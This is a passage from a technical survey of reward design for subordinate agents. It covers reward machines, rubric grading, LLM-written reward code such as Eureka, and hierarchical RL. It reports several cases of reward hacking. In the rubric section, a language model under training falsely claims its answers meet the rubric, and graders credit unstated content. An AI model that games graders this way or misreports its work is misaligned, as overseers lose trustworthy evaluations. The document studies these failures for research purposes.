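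A draft for iTHOR used the contents of the sink to infer the last delivery. If the sink held any apple, the code treated the last delivery as an apple and gave 5 points for each pickup or putdown action as long as an egg was on the table. The robot therefore got the same bonus for picking up a second apple as for correctly switching to an egg. The draft also applied the stool penalty as long as either egg was still outside the sink, even while the robot was fetching an apple. According to Qian and colleagues, other flat drafts applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down an object, so the agents didn't avoid the stool on the way.

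The two-level rewards were less prone to these errors, but 4 of the 13 scored policies in Rescue World still fell short on at least one rule. Even a rule with the right logic can fail if its reward is the wrong size. Qian and colleagues found that alternating between apples and eggs was very sensitive to reward size, so they told GPT-4o how long subtasks usually take and how large the bonus should be relative to the other rewards. The prompt gave a penalty of 0.1 points per step. If the nearest egg is 15 steps further away than the nearest apple, a 1-point bonus for switching doesn't make up for the extra 1.5 points lost by walking there. A bonus larger than the 10 points for a delivery could distract the agent from the task.

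### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small set of states, joined by arrows, that tracks the agent's progress. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) writes each arrow as ⟨u, u′, φ, r⟩. When the machine is in state u and condition φ holds, it moves to state u′ and gives reward r. A separate labelling function determines which conditions hold at each step.

For the DoorKey puzzle, the machine could start in state 0, then give 1 point and move to state 1 when the agent picks up the key. It would give another point and move to state 2 when the agent opens the door, and give 1 more when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that repeatedly drops the key and picks it up gets only 1 point for picking it up, because state 1 has no arrow for that action. The agent also observes the machine's current state, so it can learn to head for the key in state 0 and for the door in state 1.

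A reward machine can express the rule "no more than two of a kind in a row" with five states: a starting state and one each for one apple, two apples, one egg and two eggs in a row. But its number of states is fixed, so it can't count without limit, and it can't express "deliver as many eggs as apples" however many apples there are. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines have the same expressive power as regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, add a memory so that the reward can depend on a count.

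People can check a reward machine by following the arrows between its states. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses language models to write the machines and attaches a plain-language instruction to each state. The paper reports that the results were easy to interpret and modify.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, compared reward machines with plain instructions on the same tasks. In one version, a vision-language model received the whole instruction and judged whether the agent had completed it. In the other, the same model only identified individual events, such as "the drawer is open", and a reward machine kept track of progress. Agents then learned from recorded experience, with these success rates:

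| Task | Model judges the whole instruction | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, then a green, then a blue triangle | 14% | 100% |
| Open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% |
| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 9% | 53% |
| Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball | 44% | 93% |

The difference was smallest for opening the drawer and window, where the order doesn't matter and a picture shows what has been done. Another test suggests that memory explains much of the advantage. Parac and colleagues asked the model to estimate progress in pictures from successful runs, and measured how well its estimates matched the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", the match was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the pictures marked visited objects in yellow, and to 0.99 when the model was asked about each stage separately. For "reach a red object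 or a triangle", which needs no memory, asking about each part separately made almost no difference.

Experts wrote the reward machines for these training runs. When a language model wrote them from the task descriptions, 114 of 120 were equivalent to the experts' versions and the other six were malformed. A system can catch malformed machines automatically, so on tasks of this size, writing the machine is a smaller problem than detecting the events. Replacing the vision model's labels with true ones raises success at closing and locking the drawer and window from 53% to 97%, because the vision model is bad at recognising when they are closed.

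One false label can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. If a detector wrongly reports an open door in 2% of pictures, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Parac and colleagues' system therefore keeps a probability for each machine state instead of treating every label as correct. This raised success at opening the drawer and window from 59% to 98%. The method needs the vision model's rate for each kind of error, which requires some recordings with correct labels.

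### Rubrics and generated tests

When the subordinate agent is a language model that writes answers or code, the planner can specify success as a rubric (a list of criteria) or as a test program. A test program returns the same result every time, but covers only the cases its author thought of. A rubric can cover qualities that are hard to program, such as whether a medical answer mentions the main risks, but it needs another model as a grader. Some systems choose a form for each question. In Feng, Wang and colleagues' *RLAR* (2026), for example, agents either find an existing reward model or write a checking program.

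If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the grader says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for topics to mention and one for accuracy, all with equal weight. An answer that mentions all nine topics but contains a serious error scores 0.9, while an accurate answer that mentions six scores 0.7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) focuses on this step of adding up the criterion scores, which most rubric systems share.

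In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using a grader that scored answers against automatically generated rubrics. They checked the grader's verdicts against three stronger models. Of the verdicts that all three rejected, 36% gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, 35% for something the answer never stated, and 29% for something related but less precise. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training, but with a strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21%.

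A better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. On the medical questions, judges using the rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubrics, from the same three model families, preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. Still, listing what an answer should contain is much easier for a planner than listing every way it could go wrong.

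Agents can also learn to influence the grader directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model under training increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. Requiring the grader to quote supporting text for each criterion makes such claims less effective. Other countermeasures change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the agent never trains on one fixed list.

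### When the agent can't observe what the reward depends on

A correct specification can also fail because the agent lacks the information it needs to follow it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) describes LIMEN, a system that searches for the agent's observations and reward function together. A language model writes one program that turns the simulator's raw state into observations and another that computes the reward. Over 30 rounds, LIMEN trains agents on each pair of programs, measures how often they succeed, and prompts the model to improve the better pairs.

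Jaswal and colleagues compared this with searching for only the observations or only the reward, on three grid puzzles and two simulated robot tasks. These are the success rates for three of the five tasks, after retraining with the best programs from each search:

| Task | Both | Observations only | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object next to another | 99% | 99% | 19% |
| Complete several steps across rooms | 85% | 33% | 1% |
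| Follow a moving target with a robot arm | 45% | 0% | 70% |

Searching for both observations and rewards was clearly necessary only for the multi-step puzzle. In the easiest puzzle, picking up an object, searching for observations alone was enough. For a four-legged robot recovering from pushes, the joint search reached 48% and the better single search 44%. With the robot arm, adding the observation search made results worse, possibly because it produced needlessly complicated observations. The case for the joint search is that each single search failed badly on at least one task, and a designer may not know in advance which one a new task needs.

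The search is also unreliable on the task where it is most needed. When Jaswal and colleagues repeated the multi-step puzzle with five random seeds, two searches found programs that succeeded at least about 70% of the time, and three never reached 10%. Every search relied on a separate, trustworthy test of whether the agent had completed the task. In a puzzle, the simulator provides that test, but a planner that invents its own subtasks would have to write the test too.

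## Writing and revising reward code with a language model

A language model can quickly draft many reward functions, but reading the code rarely shows which one will train a good agent. Most systems therefore train an agent on each draft and compare the results, which requires a separate measure of success. LIMEN took that measure from the simulator. Other systems use a benchmark, another model or a person watching videos, and any fault that this check misses can survive every round of revision.

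### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set out a procedure that several later systems adapted:

1. GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes. It does not see any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some may crash, but even if half of all drafts did, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 1 in 65,536.
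3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each draft that runs.
4. A success measure, F, scores the policies, and the system keeps the reward function behind the best one.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward function with statistics from its training run, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, and each search had five rounds of 16 drafts. This produced up to 400 reward functions per task, each with its own training run. A search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

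The statistics show how F and each part of the reward changed during training. In one humanoid run, the reward for speed grew from about 1 to 204, while the reward for upright posture stayed near 3.3. According to the prompt, a nearly constant value means the algorithm can't optimise that part as written. GPT-4 rescaled both parts and added a penalty for effort, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The prompt's rule can be wrong, because a posture reward also stays constant if the robot is upright the whole time. Still, the statistics were useful, since the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only F. Revision also helped more than extra drafts did, since two rounds of 16 drafts scored higher than a single round of 32.

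The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards, which favored the experts. But the 83% seems to include ties. It corresponds to 24 of 29 tasks, and the detailed results show Eureka matching or beating the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other.

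Eureka can also start from an expert's reward. In a task where two robot hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, the expert's reward led to success 11% of the time, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

### Who chose the measure of success

The benchmark designers supplied F, so GPT-4 could write any reward but did not have to define success. For the humanoid, F measures the distance gained at each step, which amounts to forward speed. For most of the two-handed tasks, it is a yes-or-no test, such as whether an object is within 3 centimetres of its target.

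F can override the task description. The benchmark describes its DoorCloseInward task as opening a closed door, and GPT-4 received that description. Only drafts that scored well on F were kept, regardless of how GPT-4 interpreted the description.

A large search also exploits any errors in F, as Goodhart's law predicts. With the same bell curves as in the earlier example of random policies, the best of 16 independent drafts will look about 1.2 points better than it is, and the best of 400 about 2.1 points better. These figures are only a rough guide because Eureka's drafts build on one another. Ma and colleagues retrained policies with each final reward five times, which corrects for a lucky training run but not for anything F leaves out.

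One of their experiments suggests that F left something out. They had a person describe what was wrong with the humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward using those comments instead of the automatic statistics. Twenty students then compared videos of the resulting robot with videos of the one that Eureka had trained for speed. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran somewhat slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

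### A speed penalty that disappears at high speed

The code below is a simplified version of a reward that GPT-4 wrote during a Eureka search. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle, and GPT-4 added a penalty to discourage the hand from spinning the object too fast.

```python
def reward(angle_error, spin):
    # Up to 1 point for matching the target angle
    match = exp(-20 * angle_error)

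    # Intended to discourage spin speeds above 5
    if spin > 5:
        penalty = exp(-10 * (spin - 5))  # FLAW: shrinks as spin rises
    else:
        penalty = 0

    return match - penalty
```

The minus sign inside the exponential makes the penalty largest just above the threshold and almost zero beyond it:

| Spin speed | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
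| 6 | 0.00005 |

An agent that spins the object at 5.01 can gain 0.9 points per step by speeding up to 6. Slowing down to 5 would gain the same amount, but if faster spinning reaches the target angle sooner, the agent gets more total reward by speeding up. The reward therefore encourages the behaviour the penalty was meant to prevent. Changing the penalty to 1 − exp(−10 × (spin − 5)) fixes this, because the penalty then rises from 0 towards 1 as the object speeds up.

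Ma and colleagues present the original code as an example of revision and don't mention this problem. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the penalty, but each draft had only one training run at this stage, so some of the gain may be luck. F counts how many target angles the hand reaches in a row and ignores spin speed, so it can't reveal the flaw. The training statistics might not reveal it either, because the average penalty is close to zero both when the object turns slowly and when it turns very fast. Recording the spin speed itself would distinguish the two cases.

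### Comments from people who watch the agent

People can notice things that F ignores. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) made human comments a regular part of the loop. GPT-4 writes a reward from an instruction and a short description of the environment, written as code, then fixes any errors that appear when the reward code runs. After training, a person watches videos of the agent and says in ordinary language what should change. The person also sees the learning curve but not the code, so commenting doesn't require programming knowledge.

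Comments can clarify an ambiguous instruction. When the instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down, the robot lay the wrong way up. Given only a comment about which way the torso should face, GPT-4 wrote a reward that corrected this.

Comments can also fix a reward that doesn't work at all. GPT-4's first reward for stacking one cube on another led to no successes, even though the prompt included an expert's reward for a similar task. After two rounds of comments, the robot succeeded almost every time. Without the expert example, comments helped less. Xie and colleagues tried only three initial rewards for each version and wrote the comments themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well ordinary users would do.

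Without human comments, GPT-4's rewards roughly matched or beat expert rewards on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. In one of those 13, opening a door, GPT-4 left out the expert's final stage of holding the door steady. The agent therefore had less to learn and finished the task slightly differently. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user also needed the door to stay still.

### Safety instructions for real robots

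Some faults don't show up in a video of a simulation. A simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors, so Eureka's search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, wanted rewards that would work on real robots, so they told GPT-4 in the prompt to consider stability, smooth movement and similar qualities. Adding penalties to Eureka's finished reward would have required someone to choose the size of each one, and penalties that are too large make a robot overcautious. The search still selects the reward with the best F score, so the instruction changes only which rewards GPT-4 proposes.

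DrEureka then varies the physics of the simulation during training, so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. It first tests how far it can change each quantity, such as friction, before the trained policy fails. GPT-4 then uses the results to choose 16 sets of ranges, and a new policy trains on each set. Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a real four-legged robot, which was supposed to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second:

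| Training setup | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka's reward, fixed physics | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with safety instruction, fixed physics | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Same reward, varied physics, average of 16 policies | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Experts' reward and physics settings | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows show the effect of the safety instruction most directly. Eureka's own reward produced a policy that could not walk outside the simulator. This is only one task, but it shows that a policy can score high in simulation and still fail on a real robot.

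When GPT-4 set the ranges from its general knowledge of physics, without the test results, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved in jerky and dangerous ways, and many triggered the motors' power protection.

### Racing without a numerical score

For some tasks, nobody can write a good F. A separate group led by Michel Ma wanted a car in the video game Gran Turismo 7 to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues replaced F with a vision-language model's preferences.

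In each round, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the preferences collected so far, and the system trains an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then uses driving data and video to compare every pair of agents and pick the better one. A statistical model turns these choices into a ranking. A person watches the top agent and comments on it, and GPT-4o uses the comments to write new reward functions. The experiments used four rounds, and one of the researchers wrote all the comments.

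GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79%). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%, so the driving data helped considerably. The filter probably contributed little, because it needs about 100 past preferences to predict much better than chance, and each experiment had at most 40.

Ma and colleagues compared the agents with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward experts had refined over a long period. They also set limits on how long a car could spend touching other cars or off the track, based on the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They added the second limit because some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. Each version of the system ran ten times:

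| Version | Within both limits | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten drafts per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One draft per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten drafts per round, language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first and third versions differ only in who wrote the comments. Three or four comments from a person over the whole search raised the number of acceptable agents from three to ten. A planner that comments on its own agents would be in the same position as the third version.

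### Agents that design more of the training

Since 2025, several systems have given a language model control over more than the reward. *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) has one agent design and train another. The designer, which runs on Claude Sonnet 3.7, first rewrites the subordinate's observations, actions and reward. It then chooses the learning algorithm, network and training settings. It revises each stage up to five times using training results, and the system keeps the version with the best score.

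The first stage improved results in 83% of the cases tested, and the second brought further gains in 67%. Because the first stage changes the observations, actions and reward together, these figures don't isolate the effect of the new reward. Wei and colleagues report a gain of up to 55%, for a simulated four-legged robot, over their own run of the standard setup. The published result for that setup was higher, so the gain over it is only 24%. Agent² did worse than another published library in 2 of the 12 combinations of robot and algorithm.

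RLAR, from Feng and colleagues, does something similar for training language models. It keeps a library of scoring tools, and an agent decides whether one of them fits each question. If none does, a second agent searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model, or writes a program that checks the answer. Before adding a tool to the library, the system checks that the code runs or that the downloaded model matches its documentation. A tool that passes these checks can still give high scores to bad answers.

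Feng and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and conversation. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose 10.4% from its starting value, and Qwen3-8B's rose 61.9%. RLAR also scored slightly higher than using GPT-5 to grade every answer, with about 80% fewer GPT-5 tokens. On a set of school mathematics problems, RLAR raised Llama's accuracy from 60.5% to 73.6%, while training with a single general reward model lowered it to 11.3%. Training with rewards that people had chosen for each type of task, including exact checking of mathematical answers, also lowered accuracy, to 42.4%, so the choice of reward can't explain all of these differences. The conversation results need particular care because GPT-5 both ran RLAR's agents and graded the conversations.

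In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the planner and the subordinate are the same model. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, learns to guide several characters across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. After each round of training, it receives a breakdown of its failures and configures the map generator for the next round. For each map size, it chooses how many examples to include, how many holes they have and how often a character must wait for another to pass.

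The model trained on maps with two characters and was tested on maps with three to five. With three, 51.7% of its solutions were valid, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on maps generated with random settings and 14.8% before training. With five, the figures were 18.7%, 15.1% and 1.4%. The partly trained model also chose better settings for the generator than the original model did.

The researchers kept control of the reward and a fixed set of test maps. The best prompt told the model how the reward worked. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't invite reward hacking because the model can change only the maps. It could still choose maps that are too easy, but its results on the test maps would then stop improving.

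### Measuring how often agents exploit these rewards

The main results of Eureka, Text2Reward and DrEureka are success rates, speeds and distances, which don't show how often an agent exploited a machine-written reward. The Gran Turismo experiment comes closer to measuring this. When a language model wrote the comments, 7 of 10 final agents exceeded the limits on contact or time off the track. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, and the count doesn't distinguish agents that exploited a loophole from agents whose reward put too little weight on clean driving. Either way, the automatic process had selected a reward that produced unacceptable driving.

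For language models, Feng and colleagues tracked answer length, because models often learn that graders prefer longer answers. Averaged across all the benchmarks, Llama's answers became about a third longer when GPT-5 graded everything and about 7% shorter under RLAR. This fits their claim that RLAR is harder to exploit through wordiness, but the model that gave longer answers also scored higher on conversation (71.3 against 67.0). GPT-5 assigned those scores too, so we can't tell from them whether that model was better at conversation or only appealed to the grader.

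Mahmoud and colleagues made the most direct measurement by having stronger models recheck a weak grader's verdicts, but their test concerned rubrics instead of reward code. A similar test for reward code would need a second measure of success, hidden from both the language model and the selection step. Researchers could then count how often the hidden score falls while F rises. In the spinning example, recording the object's speed would have been enough.

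## Training a subordinate agent on a subgoal

Reward code can run without errors and still train an agent never to finish its subtask. This can happen when a planner rewards an intermediate step to give the agent feedback before its first success.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, uses a very small example to show the problem. An agent has two actions, move and stay, and there are three states:

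- In the common state, the reward is 0. Moving on succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the intermediate goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move to the final goal.
- At the final goal, the reward is M, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy is always to move. Each round takes an average of 1/ε steps in the common state and one step at each goal, so the average reward per step is

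(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

With ε at 0.01 and M at 100, a round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the reward's author sets the reward for the intermediate goal to M/20, or 5 points, instead of −1. An agent that goes on to the final goal earns 105 points per round, or only 1.03 per step, while one that stays at the intermediate goal earns 5 points per step.

| Policy | Written reward per step | True reward per step |
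|---|---|---|
| Choose actions at random | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the intermediate goal | 5 | −1 |

The best policy under the written reward is to stay at the intermediate goal forever. This earns the lowest possible true reward, less than acting at random.

With these numbers, any written reward above 0.99 for the intermediate goal traps the agent, because the final goal takes so long to reach again. In general the threshold is εM/(1 + ε), so a reward of M/20 is a trap only if ε is below 1/19. If ε were 0.1, a round would take 12 steps and earn 8.75 points per step under the written reward, and the agent would have no reason to stop halfway.

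During training, the written reward rises well above what the intended behaviour could produce, while the number of completed subtasks falls towards zero. A designer who has calculated that the intended behaviour scores about 1.03 can tell that an agent scoring 5 is doing something else.

The example comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, who also prove a more general result. The value of a state, V, measures how much reward the best policy can expect from there onward, relative to its long-run average. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate goal has a value of about 97 and the final goal about 99. The intermediate goal is therefore a good place to be, even though being there costs a point. The written reward confuses the two quantities to degree β if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

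(1 − β) × true reward + β × V

For any fixed β above zero, the agent gets trapped if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof guarantees this when ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², but the agent can also get trapped well outside these bounds. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, it gets trapped when β is 3% but not when β is 2%.

The theorem covers only this three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to stay in. They cite an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder to get to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. They also cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it.

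A learned reward can contain this mistake even if nobody writes it in. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps and choose the one that leads somewhere more promising, but the learning algorithm treats each choice as a judgment of immediate reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the algorithm learns V itself as the reward. When ε is 0.01, that reward traps the agent for any M above about 1.01. A vision-language model that compares short clips by how promising they look would cause the same problem.

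One remedy is to reward changes in progress instead of progress itself, as Zhang and colleagues do. If Φ(s) is a progress score for state s, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding a reward of this form leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Without discounting, an agent gains 5 points when it arrives at the intermediate goal, nothing for staying and loses 5 when it leaves. The factor γ matters when later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the designer leaves it out of the formula, gaining 5 points now and losing 5 on the next step is worth 5 − 4.95, or 0.05 points, so going back and forth is slightly profitable. Because the method preserves the ranking of policies, it can't correct a ranking that was wrong to begin with. For example, the two-door room still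 needs a bonus for the better exit.

### Why a simplified reward is rarely safe

A planner can't avoid simplifying, because a reward for one subtask has to leave out most of what its author cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. They call the written reward a proxy for the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

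J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the score can never make the true result worse.

For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it as it is, with nothing in between, a proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth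 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe examples are safe only if the robot doesn't act at random. In the earlier example, the owner values all three rooms equally, and the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. Allowing random behavior therefore makes the proxy hackable.

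Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. The argument is simplest for an agent that can flip a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. Scale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose some other policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. An agent that chooses the best or worst policy with equal probability scores 0.5 on both. The other policy beats this mixture on the proxy but does worse on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy has the same score on both rewards. A longer proof covers agents that can't flip a coin at the start, and the result still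 holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed.

When the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but they may allow very little simplification. Skalse and colleagues studied a world with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. For each ranking of the four that a reward can produce, a proxy can treat only one of the six pairs of policies as equal without making all four equal. A planner writing a simpler reward would have to know which pair that was.

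Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either of them. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give that policy a low score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The proxy for the attic and bedroom is not hackable by this definition if the reference policy is a robot that cleans each room half the time. That robot cleans 1.5 rooms on average, while one that maximises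 the proxy cleans at least two.

The reward for the intermediate goal in Van Roy's example fails even the looser test. Across the states that a randomly acting agent visits, the written and true rewards have a correlation above 0.99, because the 100 points at the final goal dominate both. A planner that checked its reward against recordings of an untrained agent would therefore find almost nothing wrong, yet maximising the written reward lowers the true reward from 0.48 to −1.

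Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Researchers in one study deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. A single successful test early in training is therefore weak evidence about the final policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend training in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

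Stopping before the collapse may also help. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that is penalised for moving away from a default policy chosen without knowledge of the environment. They prove that, under a mild condition, some imperfect reward and some strength of optimisation do better than the default policy, however little information the reward carries about what its author wants. The proof doesn't give the right strength for a given reward, so a designer would still have to find it by testing.

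### Subgoals that the agent can't reach

The planner can also learn the wrong thing. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) describes Hierarchical Actor-Critic, a system in which the planner sets a goal state and the subordinate has at most H steps to reach it. Early in training the subordinate usually fails. If the planner sets state A as the goal and the subordinate ends up in state B, the system records the attempt as though the goal had been B. The planner can then learn from the failed attempt what can follow from reaching B.

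However, the planner then has no record of what happened when it chose A as the subgoal. Its neural network still estimates a value for A, and that estimate may be high by accident. If so, the planner keeps choosing A, the subordinate keeps ending up in a different state, and the system keeps recording that state. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), another paper on the system, points out that the estimate for A may never change.

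Levy and colleagues fix this by testing about 30% of the subgoals. During a test, the subordinate follows its current policy without the random variation it normally uses to explore. If it misses the subgoal, the planner receives a reward of −H. In their three-level systems, H was 10 and each ordinary planner step earned −1, so a failed test was penalized as much as ten ordinary steps.

The random variation has to stop during a test because it causes failures itself. Outside tests, the agent chose a completely random action 20% of the time, so its chance of going ten steps without one was 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A planner penalized for every miss would mostly learn about this randomness.

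Levy and colleagues tried both alternatives. Without any testing, planners always learned to set subgoals that were too far away and gave them high values. With a penalty for every miss, the system also did significantly worse, probably because planners chose very close subgoals and then needed long sequences of them.

Failed tests also lower the average value of subgoals that the subordinate can't reach yet but could learn to. Suppose the planner has ten records for such a subgoal, eight with a value of −3 and two from failed tests with a value of −10. The average is −4.4, so the subgoal looks somewhat worse than it would without the tests, but not impossible. This is useful because the subordinate couldn't practise the subgoal if the planner gave up on it completely.

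When a subgoal is unreachable, the planner keeps requesting it, the subordinate almost never reaches it, and the planner's estimate of its value stays high. This pattern is easy to spot if someone records each request and the state that followed.

### Learning from subordinates that keep changing

When both levels train together, the planner's experience also goes out of date. Suppose a planner asks an untrained robot to go 4 metres east, and the robot moves only 1. Later the robot learns to go exactly as far as the planner asks. The old record still shows the robot moving 1 metre when asked for 4, so a planner that learns from it may ask for 4 metres when the robot needs to move only 1.

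*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a system that rewrites the goals in old records to suit the current subordinate. Discarding the records would be simpler but would waste data. For each record, HIRO looks for a goal that would make the current subordinate take the recorded actions. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. The planner then learns from the record as if it had set the best-matching goal.

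HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic can rewrite the same record differently. Suppose the robot now covers half of any distance the planner requests. HIRO would change the old request from 4 metres to about 2, because a 2-metre request now produces the recorded 1-metre movement. Hierarchical Actor-Critic would change it to 1 metre, because it trains the planner as if the subordinate were already perfect. What the planner learns this way stays valid as the subordinate improves, but until it does, the planner may rely on abilities the subordinate lacks, which is a second reason for testing subgoals.

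Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when it had to push a block out of its way, and in 66% when it had to push a block into a gap and walk across. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress. A version of HIRO that left old goals unchanged worked fairly well overall, but did clearly worse than the full method on the two tasks with blocks.

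Another option is to train the subordinate first and then freeze it, so the planner works with an agent that doesn't change. Nachum and colleagues tried this with 2 million steps of initial training. The pretrained agent beat HIRO on a simpler task, gathering apples while avoiding bombs, but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where different stages needed different movements. Training the listeners first had worked well in the feudal speaker-and-listener task, which had only a few fixed goals to practise.

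Researchers disagree about which way of rewriting goals works better. Levy and colleagues found that Hierarchical Actor-Critic significantly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. But their system also used failed attempts as practice for other goals at both levels, and HIRO did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting the planner's records. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two methods on a U-shaped maze. Agents trained with either method learned faster than agents whose old goals were left unchanged, and HIRO's method worked better.

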